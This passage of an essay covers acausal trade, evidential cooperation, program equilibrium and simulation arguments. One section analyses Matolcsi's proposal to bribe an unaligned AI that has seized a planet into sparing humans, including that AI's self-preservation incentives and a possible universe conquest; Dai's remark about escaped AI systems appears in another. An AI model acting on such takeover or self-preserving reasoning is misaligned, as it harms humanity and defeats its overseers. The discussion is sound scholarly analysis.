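Stopping a simulation early is not a complete safeguard, because she might still work out how it ends. Oesterheld makes a similar point about the donation ladder, in which each player can help only the next one down. When the players know their places, the 42nd defects only because she has thought through what the 41 before her will do. Many decision theories, Oesterheld remarks, would therefore recommend not thinking about it. A civilisation with a good enough theory of history could lose its reason to cooperate in the same way, without running any simulation to the end.

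Finnveden offers a more general way to tell which evidence is safe. He assumes that agents cannot observe or predict one another's choices. Write d for how much one agent's choice raises the chance of a matching choice by another, and d(e) for the same effect after learning some fact e. He proves that if each possible finding is equally likely whatever the first agent chooses, then:

Σ P(e) × d(e) = d

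So the evidence may raise or lower the correlation, but on average leaves it unchanged. Suppose a simulator thinks there is an even chance that a civilisation reasons as she does. If it does, her helping makes it 40 percentage points more likely to help, and if it doesn't, her choice has no effect. The average effect is therefore 20 points. If she studies how the civilisation reasons, she will learn whether the figure is 40 or zero, and she can direct her help accordingly.

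The 99%-reliable report fails this test. The woman who receives it has a 59.8% chance of hearing "cooperates" if she cooperates and a 40.2% chance if she defects. Because her own choice affects what she expects to hear, the report can reduce her influence whatever its content.

Finnveden also asks which correlations are worth investigating. He imagines that Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Carol's, and Carol's is evidence about Alice's, but not the other way round. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. As in the one-way case described earlier, Alice should help Carol, because that is evidence that Bob will help her. She thinks each link has an even chance of being perfect or absent, and for 10 cents she can find out which is true of any one link. Her options include:

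- **Pay Carol without checking.** She expects 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.
- **Check her own link to Bob, and pay Carol only if it exists.** Bob's matching policy is to pay Alice only if his link to Carol exists, so both links must exist for Alice to gain from her influence. She expects 0.25 × $3 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.15.
- **Check Carol's link to her, and pay Carol only if it exists.** Bob's matching policy is to pay Alice only if her link to him exists, and in any other case she could not have influenced him anyway. She expects 0.5 × $3 − $0.50 − $0.10 = $0.90.

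So Alice does best to find out who can influence her, and has no reason to find out whom she can influence. Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it. The result is more ordinary when two agents are in the same position. Suppose their correlation is equally likely to be 50 points or 10. Paying $1 to send the other $3 then loses each of them 10 cents on average. If both check the correlation first and pay only when it is 50, each gains an average of 25 cents, minus the cost of checking.

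This is useful to a simulator, because she can study whether a civilisation would see its choices as evidence about hers without finding out what it chose.

### Learning one's own position

Knowing how common each set of values is can also undermine cooperation by showing a cooperator how strong her position is. Finnveden imagines that Alice and Bob each have an even chance of gaining power, and agree that whoever gets it will divide the resources equally between their two sets of values. Suppose power brings 100 units of resources, and spending x units on a person's values is worth √x to that person. Without the deal, each expects 0.5 × √100 = 5. With it, each is certain of √50, or about 7.1. But once Alice learns that she will have the power, keeping the deal gives her 7.1 instead of 10.

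The same could happen to a civilisation that counts the values in its simulations. In the example where helping means giving up 1 unit so that the other side gains 5, members of a 90% majority got 0.5 if everyone helped and 0.9 if nobody did. The minority got 4.5 and 0.1. An agent who thought she was equally likely to be on either side would expect 2.5 if everyone helped and 0.5 if nobody did, so she would gladly agree to cooperate. If she then learned from her simulations that she belonged to the majority, she would want to withdraw or ask for better terms.

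Oesterheld suggests that civilisations might even hide from one another to preserve this kind of ignorance. If they all advertised their strength, the most powerful one would learn that no other was stronger and lose its reason to be friendly.

Finnveden considers a less drastic solution, using the analogy of a market whose traders are unsure how much they will value one another's goods. If they investigate, the goods can go to those who value them most, but some traders will also gain bargaining power and others will lose it. He suggests that it might be best for the traders to agree on their bargaining power before investigating, though he has not shown that this is optimal. For cooperators, this would mean settling how to divide the gains before running the simulations. They could then use the results to decide how to help, but not to renegotiate the division.

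### Choosing not to look

Avoiding free information goes against a well-known theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. As Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now*, the theorem holds that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before she acts. The proof is that an agent who looks first can choose the best act for each thing she might see, which does at least as well in every case as one act chosen in advance.

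The theorem assumes that looking does not affect anything the success of her act depends on. For a causal reasoner, listening to the postal worker meets this condition, because listening has no effect on the other players. For an evidential reasoner, listening is evidence that similar players are listening too, and players who listen defect. If all the players think alike, each gets $5 if they listen and $38 if they cover their ears.

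Critics have long accused EDT of recommending wilful ignorance. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. If she sees what is in it, she will take both boxes regardless of what she finds. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she expects about $1,000. If she pays not to see, she will take only the opaque box and probably find $1,000,000. EDT therefore recommends paying.

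Because the agent here is paying to stop her later self from making a choice she would now regret, Isaacs and Levinstein find this less troubling for EDT than cases where nothing later depends on the information. Their example of such a case is John, whose captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever it is red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice.

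If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, the light he is looking at may be red only because he rigged it, so the chance seems lower. Under EDT, he should therefore pay, even though paying won't affect whether he is tortured. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this depends on a disputed view about how to reason when you don't know which round you are in.

A cooperator who stops her simulations before the decisive choice is more like the agent with the boxes than like John, because what she learned could undermine a decision she has yet to make. But a civilisation that had already fixed its policy, and avoided simulations only because they might show that few others cooperate, would be making John's mistake.

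### Committing before looking

Updateless agents have less need to avoid information. In counterfactual mugging, they pay $100 after losing the toss because, before the toss, being someone who pays was worth $4,950 on average. Oesterheld applies the same reasoning to the postal worker example. If similar players all commit in advance to cooperate whatever the postal worker says, a prediction that they will defect can no longer be self-fulfilling.

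Such a commitment is risky because the other players may not be similar after all. Suppose that with probability q, all nineteen will adopt whatever policy you adopt, and that otherwise 18 will defect and one will cooperate regardless of what you do. Committing gives you $38 in the first case and $2 in the second, while deciding after you hear the prediction gives you $5 and $7. Committing is better when q is above 5/38, or about 13%. This is also the threshold in the original donation game, so the clerk's announcement no longer makes any difference.

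An updateless cooperator can still use what she learns. In Oesterheld's example, someone bites into an apple, finds that it tastes foul and throws it away, as she would have planned to do in that case. A cooperator can likewise plan to help whichever values her simulations show to be common. But she gives up the option of withdrawing when they show that she could do better alone.

The difficulty is deciding which earlier standpoint to adopt. Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging has already landed, and a friend who is right 99.9% of the time tells you it came up tails. The next day the predictor confirms this and asks for $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950. After your friend's report, its expected value was 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. You were uncertain at both times, so going back to a point before you knew the result is not enough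 to decide whether to pay. With these stakes, committing to pay is worthwhile only while you think the chance of heads is above about 1%.

The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed cohesive decision theory in 2010. As Isaacs and Levinstein summarise it, an agent should follow the plan she would have chosen to commit herself to when her life began. It is not obvious why birth should be the right moment, particularly for a civilisation or a machine that may start out with a great deal of knowledge. If she reasons from an even earlier standpoint, before she knew her own values, she has no particular values to bargain for, so her policy would look more like impartial concern for everyone than like a deal. Cooperators who choose different standpoints may also reach different terms.

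An agent who becomes updateless late cannot recover the correlations she has already lost. Finnveden shows why with an example in which Alice and Bob each install a program to play for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice thinks Bob is equally likely to install a program that always defects or an updateless one, which would almost certainly make the same choice as an updateless program of hers. If she installed the updateless program, it would pay, because it would value paying at 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. But Alice believes her choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob installs or what it will do. She therefore installs the program that defects, which saves her $1 and, as far as she can tell, loses her nothing.

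Finnveden expects this to hold generally. An evidential reasoner who designs a successor will want it to benefit the agents she was correlated with when she designed it, whatever correlations it has later. This gives a civilisation a reason to commit to cooperating before it runs its simulations. If it has already watched everyone else decide, it will see little to gain from becoming the kind of agent that would have cooperated.

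### Free-riding on a sample

A civilisation is most tempted to accept others' help without giving any when it has seen so many of them choose that its own choice gives it little further evidence about how others choose.

Davidson's proposed remedy is to reward only civilisations seen to be generous in simulations, which requires that few go unobserved. If each civilisation simulates one other chosen at random, about 37% are never simulated. That share falls below 1% if each simulates five others, and to practically zero if each simulates a million.

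Suppose a civilisation gives up 1 unit by helping, and those who simulate it will together give it 3 units if they see it help. If their simulations show its true behaviour with probability q, helping raises its expected reward by 3 × (2q − 1) units. This is more than the 1 unit it gives up if q is above two thirds. At 99% accuracy, helping leaves the civilisation better off by 1.94 units on average.

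It may be hard to reach that accuracy. Simulators can reproduce only a kind of civilisation and must hope that civilisations of that kind behave alike. If the decision to free-ride depends on small accidents, such as who leads the civilisation that year, the simulations will often predict it wrongly. Simulators would also have to run each history until the civilisation had simulations of its own. If every civilisation runs a million simulations, a million complete copies of these programmes would contain a trillion histories. Simulators would need shortcuts, such as giving the simulated civilisation rough results instead of full simulations. Davidson also suggests that a simulator could insert its own universe into the simulations that its simulated civilisations run, so that the trade goes both ways.

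This arrangement is simulation-based trade rather than ECL. It works better the more the parties know about one another's choices, whereas in ECL that knowledge weakens the evidence that cooperation depends on. Finnveden's results do not cover this kind of trade, because he assumes that agents cannot predict one another.

But the arrangement may still need something like ECL to give simulators a reason to reward generous civilisations. Once a simulator has seen a civilisation behave generously, rewarding it will not change what it did. An evidential cooperator can take her decision to reward it as evidence that whoever is simulating her will reward her too, just as Alice's payment to her right was evidence of a payment from her left. A causal reasoner would need another motive, such as the suspicion that she is in a simulation herself and that someone is watching to see whether she gives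 the reward.

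## Other acausal reasons to run simulations

A civilisation that thinks it may be in a simulation could have reasons to simulate others even if it does not care what they value. Paul Almond made two proposals of this kind in 2010, and Oesterheld quotes both in an appendix.

### Simulating others as evidence about oneself

Suppose a civilisation would rather not be in a simulation, perhaps because the makers could switch it off. Almond argues that if it decides to develop simulations, the decision is evidence that similar civilisations do so too, including any that might be simulating it. A decision not to develop them is evidence that fewer civilisations run simulations, and therefore that the civilisation is not in one itself, so abstaining looks like a way to lower that risk.

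Other civilisations might like to be in a simulation if its makers were kind, because kind makers could protect them from extinction or give them an afterlife. A civilisation that hoped for this could run many simulations, treat the inhabitants well, and take its own kindness as evidence that its makers are kind. Almond adds that a civilisation without the computing power could start by setting up a legal or corporate body to make sure that such simulations, with an afterlife, are run in the future.

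Oesterheld notes that a civilisation's decision to run simulations may have a negligible effect on its chance of being in one. Suppose a share f of original civilisations run simulations, and each simulates N civilisations. There are fN simulated civilisations for every original one, so the share of all civilisations that are simulated is fN/(1 + fN). The table shows how this share changes if one civilisation's decision to simulate raises its estimate of f from 1% to 2%.

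| Civilisations simulated by each simulator | Share simulated if f is 1% | Share simulated if f is 2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 16.7% | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 99.990% | 99.995% | 0.005 points |

If simulators can run vast numbers of simulations, nearly every civilisation is in one whatever any of them decides, so abstaining from running them achieves almost nothing. The proposal to be kind could still make a difference in that case, because if the estimated share of kind makers rises from 1% to 2%, the chance of kind treatment doubles. But that is a gain of only one percentage point, so the afterlife would have to be worth more than a hundred times what the makers give up to run the kind simulations.

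*Simulation Expectation* (Thomas 2021) raises a different difficulty. Running simulations could be evidence that one's own world is the original, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations of their own. For example, if an original world runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more, 99% of all the worlds run none. Thomas is replying to Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene, who have both claimed that someone who found herself about to run a huge number of simulations should become confident that she is in one.

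Both effects can occur together. Imagine 200 original civilisations, half from a cautious culture in which 10% decide to run simulations and half from a bold culture in which 90% do. Each one that goes ahead simulates ten civilisations of its own culture, and these face the same decision. No civilisation knows which culture it belongs to or whether it is an original.

| Decision | Originals | Simulated | Share simulated |
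|---|---|---|---|
| Run simulations | 100 | 820 | 89% |
| Run none | 100 | 180 | 64% |

A civilisation that decides to run simulations has more reason to think it is in one, as Almond says. Suppose the makers save computing power by stopping nine out of ten simulated civilisations before they reach the decision. That leaves 82 simulated civilisations that go ahead and 18 that don't, so the simulated share falls to 45% of those that go ahead and 15% of those that don't. Reaching the decision is now strong evidence of being an original, as Thomas argues, but deciding to go ahead is still evidence of being simulated.

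Almond's proposals also require the makers to be similar to the civilisations they simulate. He imagines makers whose past closely resembles the simulated civilisation's present. If the makers are alien researchers or machines with quite different concerns, a civilisation's kindness is poor evidence that its makers are kind.

### Cooperating by prediction

Two parties who reason differently could still cooperate if they could predict each other. Each would adopt a policy of cooperating only if it predicted that the other would. This would give both an incentive to cooperate, much as players in a repeated game have when they copy each other's last move. But predicting each other leads to an infinite regress, because what each party will do depends on what the other will do.

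Oesterheld discusses this problem with Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), using a game between computer programs. Two players each submit a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing whether to take $1 for its own player or give $3 to the other player. Each player gets $3 if both programs give and $1 if both take.

Writers in the 1980s already knew of a program that makes cooperation stable. It gives if the other program is identical to it and takes otherwise. If one player submits this program, the other can do no better than submit it too. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs take. A program that runs its opponent and copies the result avoids this problem, but two such programs would run each other forever.

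Barasz and colleagues proposed a solution in 2014. Their program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. This looks just as circular, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem breaks the circle. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate":

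1. If the statement is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program will then cooperate, so the statement will be true.
3. Anyone who reads the code can prove steps 1 and 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable.
5. The programs find the proof and cooperate.

No real program can search for ever, but in 2019 Andrew Critch showed that this still works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. The two programs can have different limits.

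The same reasoning can also produce the worse outcome. If each program searches for a proof that the other will defect, and defects when it finds one, both will defect. The players must therefore choose the right statement for their programs to try to prove. It is also hard to prove anything about most complicated programs.

Oesterheld's own solution is a program that cooperates with some small probability ε without simulating its opponent, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies what it does. When two such programs play each other, each simulation in the resulting chain of simulations has a probability ε of ending the chain. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program above it copies the one below, so both players cooperate and get $3.

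The chain has an average of 1/ε levels, counting the original program. If ε is 5%, the average is 20 levels, or 19 simulations, and the chance of more than 100 levels is about 0.6%. A player who always defects then gets $1 from her own program and an average of $0.15 (0.05 × $3) from the other, far less than the $3 she would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable for any ε below two thirds.

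Filan found the long chain wasteful, since a smaller ε means more rounds of simulation with the same result. Oesterheld answered that a clever program could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. He also thinks the simulating and proof-seeking programs would cooperate with each other. A proof-seeking program that checks whether its cooperation would lead the other program to cooperate can prove that it would. It therefore cooperates, and the simulating program copies it.

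Filan also complained that Oesterheld's program cooperates even with a program that would cooperate regardless, such as a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Oesterheld agreed that this would be worth fixing but thought it would be hard. An apparent unconditional cooperator may also be a test, because its owner could have another program that cooperates only with those who treat such cooperators well.

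Applying the program to civilisations would take far more computing power. Each simulated civilisation would run the next simulation, and the civilisation at the top would have to supply the computing for all of them. Suppose simulating a computation takes 10% more work than running it directly, and this overhead compounds at each level. The work at level k is then proportional to 1.1^k. With ε at 5%, the chance of reaching that level is 0.95^k, so the expected work there is proportional to 1.045^k, which grows with k. The expected total is therefore infinite, and would be finite only if the overhead were below about 5.3%. Raising ε to 50% would allow an overhead of nearly 100%, but a civilisation that did this would help defectors half the time.

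Distant civilisations also cannot read each other's code. In the program game, even a causal reasoner has reason to submit a cooperative program, because the other program will read it and respond. A civilisation that simulates a kind of alien it will never meet can only guess what its partner is like, and nothing it does can affect the partner's guess about it. It would have a causal reason to cooperate only if it thought it might be inside the partner's simulation.

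The idea is more plausible for parties who once knew each other. In a 2026 forum discussion, one commenter imagined factions on Earth that cannot agree on what to do with space, so they send probes with different values to different regions. Once the probes are too far apart to communicate, they build large computers, simulate one another, and find that some would do better with each other's regions. Each of those probes then serves the other's values if its simulations suggest the other will do the same.

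Such probes would have a shared history and might know exactly how their partners were built, so they could predict each other well. The commenter admitted that the story was designed to favour acausal trade, and thought it plausible that limits on simulation would rule out trade between universes.

### Norms instead of simulations

Critch, whose theorem made proof-based cooperation possible with limited searches, argues in *acausal normalcy* (2023) that two civilisations could reach an agreement by writing out arguments about each other. This would take much less computation than nested simulation, which he thinks is the wrong way to picture such agreements. An argument can refer to itself and still be finite, as the proof-seeking programs show.

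Critch also thinks that deals between pairs of civilisations are inefficient. A civilisation would do better to work out what distant civilisations in general want or tolerate, because many of them might then reward it. These civilisations could settle on shared norms as well as exchange favours. He expects the most widely shared norms to concern respect for boundaries, such as the skin around a body, the fence around a home or the border of a state. One such norm would be that a civilisation should not enter another's territory without its consent. He regards much of moral philosophy as an early attempt to find such norms.

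Wei Dai replied to the post by asking why the result would be norms, when each civilisation could work out its ultimate values and merge them with everyone else's into a single utility function, much as Oesterheld proposes for ECL. Dai added that many of the participants might be AI systems that had escaped their makers' control, which would make their agreement even harder to predict.

Critch answered that merging values is risky and needs rules. The parties have to choose how to combine their values, and must guard against anyone who exaggerates their preferences to gain more weight. He thinks they would need norms about boundaries before they could agree on a utility function. But a bargaining formula could also settle these questions, and he does not show that distant reasoners would think of boundaries first.

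Another reader of *acausal normalcy* compared the proposal with ECL. Under ECL, there is one best compromise, and anyone who departs from it wastes gains from trade. An individual's values would only slightly affect what she does, since they are a single sample from the values across the universe. The reader wondered whether there is also one best set of norms.

The proof-seeking programs suggest that self-supporting arguments alone would not pick out a single norm. The same construction supports cooperation or defection, depending on which the programs try to prove, and it could presumably support many other norms. Civilisations would need another reason to start from the same norm. Respect for boundaries is a reasonable candidate because boundaries are easy to notice and almost all living things have them.

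Critch makes a good case that civilisations could agree on simple norms without long chains of simulations. His argument is less persuasive for exchanges of favours between agents with unusual goals, because a civilisation cannot use general arguments to work out what a particular kind of alien wants. He doubts that AI systems would automatically discover and follow the simple norms, and he does not offer these norms as a solution to AI safety.

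### Offers to agents who may be simulated

A civilisation could also run simulations to influence agents who cannot tell whether they are in one. Rolf Nelson suggested a version of this in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed the idea as "anthropic capture". The most detailed proposal, Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), concerns an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with those of its makers) that has taken control of a planet.

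Suppose that some civilisations like ours build AI safely, go on to control many galaxies, and simulate large numbers of societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an unaligned AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators reward it if it leaves the humans alive and free and changes its own code so that it will never harm them. It must do this before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The reward is ten real planets to use as it likes, within limits such as a ban on torture. If the AI doesn't comply, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

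An AI that takes over a real planet will see the same things. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, by sparing humanity it loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. It should therefore comply if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is more than one in eleven. An AI that uses causal rather than evidential reasoning would also comply, because if it is in a simulation, its restraint causes the reward.

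The offer is a bad trade for the civilisations that make it. Suppose F civilisations lose control of their AI for each one that succeeds, and each success runs m simulations and promises r planets in each. An AI in this position should put the odds that it is simulated at m to F, so it complies if m × r is greater than F. If every simulated AI complies, each success has to hand over m × r planets, while the real AIs spare only F. So the simulators give up more planets than they save, whatever combination of m and r they use to get the AIs to comply.

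Matolcsi accepts that this is a bad deal for anyone who wants only to maximise total welfare. He would make it anyway, because he does not want his friends and their children to die, and a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily spare the planets. If 99 civilisations fail for each one that succeeds, the simulators need to promise just over 99 planets, for example ten planets in each of ten simulations.

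Compensating the AI for one planet might not be enough, because sparing humans might also delay its expansion into space. The quickest way to start colonising could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Toby Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that the loss from a year's delay, including space taken by rival civilisations, would be at most one part in a hundred million of the reachable universe. If 99 civilisations fail for each one that succeeds, compensation for a year's delay would take about a millionth of each successful civilisation's resources.

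Nate Soares, who has long argued that decision theory will not save humanity from a hostile AI, thinks success may be far too rare for such an offer to work. If success would take the equivalent of 75 lucky coin tosses, there are about 4 × 10²² failures for each success. The survivors could then hardly get back a single star in exchange for everything they had. Matolcsi replies that the simulators could descend from any civilisation similar enough to ours to have thought of the same offer, not just from a branch of history that recently split from ours. That civilisation could have been much better prepared than ours.

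Soares also sees no particular reason for the AI to expect a reward for kindness. Simulators could have many aims, and if the AI thought some were just as likely to reward it for killing everyone, the two offers would cancel out. Matolcsi thinks human descendants would stand out as likely simulators of a human world. He published his proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and take it as evidence that successful civilisations would offer a reward for kindness.

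Soares and Matolcsi also disagreed, without resolving the matter, about how likely the AI should think it is that its world is a simulation. Soares argues that the simulators have to guess which AI systems arise elsewhere, and that almost all their guesses will be wrong. Similarly, if gas has spread from one corner to fill a chamber, almost no plausible arrangement of its molecules would return to that corner if time ran backwards. An AI that looks for the simplest explanation of what it sees should then be confident that its world is real. Matolcsi answers that the AI is no better than the simulators at telling which histories really occur. If half of civilisations avoid an AI takeover and each of these simulates two takeovers, there are two simulated takeovers for each real one. An AI that knew only this would assign a two-thirds probability to being simulated, and further details about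 its world would not change that figure if they were equally likely in both cases.

An AI that cares mainly about its own survival might also make itself a better offer by conquering the universe, running many simulations of its own early life and rewarding every copy. Matolcsi isn't sure whether it would prefer this to handing power to humans, but thinks it would still spare them because doing so would take so few resources. He says the plan could also fail if the AI dismissed the idea of simulations, wanted something that no decent simulator could grant, or killed billions of people while taking over.

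The simulators would also have to create the AI, and perhaps the people around it. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be unconscious or played by willing actors. If that were impossible, he would give them a good afterlife, so that everyone ended up glad to exist. The AI may also be conscious. If the simulators made only unconscious AIs, a conscious AI in the real world could tell that it was not in a simulation.

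It is harder to explain why a civilisation would keep the promise. Once it has succeeded, nothing it does can affect an AI in another world, so a causal reasoner would keep the planets for itself. To honour the promise, a civilisation would need to be bound by an earlier commitment, reason updatelessly, or see its own generosity as evidence that similar civilisations are generous. A causal reasoner therefore has little reason to make the offer, though it can accept one.

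### How these mechanisms differ from ECL

ECL does not require anyone to be in a simulation, and each of the other mechanisms can work without something that ECL needs.

| | ECL | Almond's proposals | Mutual prediction | Offers to possibly simulated agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parties | They reason alike | They reason alike | Each acts on a prediction of the other | The simulator rewards what it sees |
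| What a party needs to know | Roughly what others value and how common those values are | That it may be in a simulation | How a particular partner decides | That it may be in a simulation, and what earns the reward |
| What a party must care about | Distant places | Its own fate | What its partner can provide | The reward |
| Whether it moves a causal reasoner | No, except towards future copies | No | Only if the partner can respond to its choice, or it may be in the partner's simulation | Yes, if it receives the offer |

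Oesterheld suggests that superrational cooperation is a special case of acausal trade, in which the parties' similarity already links their decisions. Parties who instead rely on predicting and mirroring each other's behaviour have to create the link themselves. This is much harder, so most discussions of mutual prediction are about superintelligent AI. But parties who can do it may be able to trade with agents whose reasoning is completely unlike their own, to whom ECL applies least.

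Mutual prediction can also avoid ECL's main drawback, which is that a cooperator's values lose out when other agents who share them also help strangers. In a deal based on accurate predictions, each of those agents gives something up only if its own partner helps in return. The losses and gains then grow together, so it does not matter whether the cooperator's choice is more strongly correlated with the choices of agents who share her values than with those of strangers.

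On the other hand, under these deals a civilisation helps only those it predicts will help in return, whereas ECL can give a powerful civilisation a reason to spare a weak one that could never help it.

Threats are also a greater danger when one party's behaviour depends on a prediction of the other's. Evidential cooperators cannot issue threats, but a simulator could threaten to harm any agent that disobeys. Matolcsi rules out torture for this reason, and agrees with Soares that an intelligent AI might refuse to give in anyway. But some of his own terms are close to a threat. He would guarantee the survival of a simulated AI that cares only about surviving if it handed power to an AI that shared human values, but give it a 50% chance if it merely spared the humans and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them. An AI that already exists and wants to survive may see little difference between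 losing a reward and being punished, though Matolcsi could reply that it would never have existed without the simulation.

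## What the argument implies about our own situation

If cooperators elsewhere simulate pivotal periods in enough detail, some of the people who seem to be living through one are inside a simulation. We may be among them, because our civilisation does not seem to have settled its lasting values yet and could do so fairly soon. In 2003, Nick Bostrom made a more general argument of this kind that did not rely on trade.

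### Bostrom's three alternatives

Bostrom considered simulations that contain conscious people with lives like ours. As Greene explains in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), he concluded that at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations.
2. Almost all civilisations that can run them have no interest in doing so.
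3. We are probably living in one.

The argument depends on how many simulations a civilisation could run. Greene cites an estimate that one advanced computer could simulate the whole of human history a million times a second. If even a small share of civilisations survive and want to run such simulations, simulated people will far outnumber unsimulated people. Someone who cannot tell which she is should then think she is probably simulated. Bostrom recommends dividing one's confidence between the three claims, which gives about a one in three chance that we are simulated.

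The argument assumes that a program can be conscious if it does what a brain does. It also assumes that people's confidence that they are simulated should match the proportion of people who are, which some philosophers dispute. In *Are You a Sim?*, Brian Weatherson objects that someone with particular information about whether she belongs to a group should rely on that rather than on the group's share of the population. For example, a woman who has seen her own test results should not estimate her chance of having a disease from how common the disease is.

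The exact pattern of cracks in her ceiling does not give her such information about whether she is simulated. A simulator is unlikely to reproduce that pattern, but every simulated person could say the same about her own ceiling. Suppose there is one original world and nine simulations, each with a different pattern. Before she looked up, she had no more reason to expect this pattern in the original than in any of the simulations, so seeing it leaves a nine in ten chance that she is simulated. To lower that chance, she would need to notice something more common in original worlds than in simulated ones.

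### What a trading motive adds

ECL makes Bostrom's second claim less likely. A civilisation that wants to trade acausally has a use for information about distant values, whatever its own goals are and even if it has lost all interest in its ancestors. It also has a reason to run many simulations. Greene makes a similar point about historical research. To find out what caused the First World War, a researcher would have to run many simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends, whereas someone who only wanted to watch the war could run it once.

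Traders would also have a reason to simulate times like ours. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Davidson argues that our world is exactly what they would choose, because it comes just before a civilisation can lock in its deals. Even if humans die out or ban such simulations, aliens might still simulate a species like ours.

Most people who seem to live in a pivotal period could be simulated even if few civilisations run simulations. If one original civilisation in a thousand ran 10,000 histories, as in an earlier example, there would be ten simulated pivotal periods for each original one, and someone who seemed to live in such a period would have a 91% chance of being simulated. If only one in a million did so, the chance would be about 1%. These figures assume that simulators choose each kind of civilisation in proportion to how common it is, and that every simulation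 is detailed enough to contain conscious people, which coarse models would not be.

### Being simulated and being early

Ngo has suggested that ECL might also explain why we find ourselves at a pivotal time. If civilisations go on to fill galaxies, nearly all minds will live long after their civilisation's pivotal period, so it seems strange to be here so early. Some people answer that we are in a simulation of that period. Ngo notes that this explains our position only if such simulations contain a significant share of all future minds. Otherwise it is still strange to be in one instead of living in the future itself. He proposes that trade could give civilisations a reason to run enough simulations to reach that share.

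This involves two questions. Let H be the number of minds in original pivotal periods, S the number in simulated ones, and F the number of other later minds. People who lived before the pivotal period are few enough to ignore.

- The chance that someone who seems to live in a pivotal period is simulated is S/(S + H).
- The chance that a mind picked at random seems to live in one is (S + H)/(S + H + F).

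Bostrom's argument is about the chance of being simulated, which does not depend on F, whereas Ngo's puzzle is about the chance of seeming to live at a pivotal time, which depends heavily on it. The table shows both chances when H is 10¹⁰ and F is 10³⁰.

| Simulated minds (S) | Chance that someone who seems to live in a pivotal period is simulated | Chance that a random mind seems to live in one |
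|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10¹² | 99% | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁶ | 99.9999% | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 10²⁸ | almost 100% | 1% |
| 10³⁰ | almost 100% | 50% |

If there are 10¹² simulated minds, we should already be 99% confident that we are simulated. But for even 1% of all minds to seem to live at a pivotal time, there would have to be 10¹⁶ times that many simulated minds. So it is quite possible that we are in a simulation and that our place in time is still extraordinarily unusual.

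Trade alone is unlikely to produce so many simulations. The earlier spending formula implies that a rich civilisation would use only a tiny fraction of its energy on them, and the tests of theories that Ngo describes in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* might need relatively few simulations.

His explanation could still work if the rest of the future contains few minds. F is calculated from numbers of minds, and an advanced civilisation might use most of its computing for calculations that nobody experiences. Suppose simulations of pivotal periods take a millionth of all computing, and other minds take another millionth. If each mind needs the same amount of computing, it will seem to half of all minds that they live at a pivotal time.

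### Two ways of reasoning from one's existence

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as a particular kind of observer at a particular place and time. Philosophers disagree about how to do it, and two rules dominate the debate:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class.
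- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. This favours theories on which more observers are in your position.

If someone knows S and H, both rules give S/(S + H) as her chance of being simulated, as long as her reference class includes everyone who seems to live in a pivotal period. The rules can disagree when she doesn't know how many simulations there are. Suppose she starts out 99% confident that there are no simulated minds and 1% confident that there are 10¹⁶. With the same H and F as before, there are about a million times as many people in her position if the simulations exist. SIA therefore multiplies the odds that they exist by about a million, and she ends up about 99.99% confident that she is simulated. SSA gives the same answer if her reference class is all minds, because the share of minds in her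 position also rises by a factor of about a million. But if her reference class is only people who seem to live in a pivotal period, everyone in it is in her position whether or not the simulations exist, so she learns nothing from her position and her chance of being simulated stays at about 1%.

Thomas also argues that we are much more likely to be simulated than not. His argument uses the expected number of simulations, which can be huge even if the chance that any exist is small. One reply is that, by Bostrom's reasoning, we are very unlikely to be originals in a world full of simulations. So if we assume that we are originals, we should expect few simulations, and the expected number may not be large.

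The choice of rule matters even more for Ngo's puzzle. Someone might consider three theories. On the first, nobody lives after the original pivotal periods. On the second, there is a vast future with 10¹⁶ simulated minds. On the third, the future is just as vast but includes 10³⁰ simulated minds, so that half of all minds seem to live at a pivotal time.

| Theory | Initial confidence | SSA, all minds | SSA, only people who seem to live in a pivotal period | SIA |
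|---|---|---|---|---|
| No later minds | 10% | 99.5% | 10% | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Vast future, few simulations | 89.9% | 10⁻¹³ | 89.9% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Vast future, half simulations | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | almost 100% |

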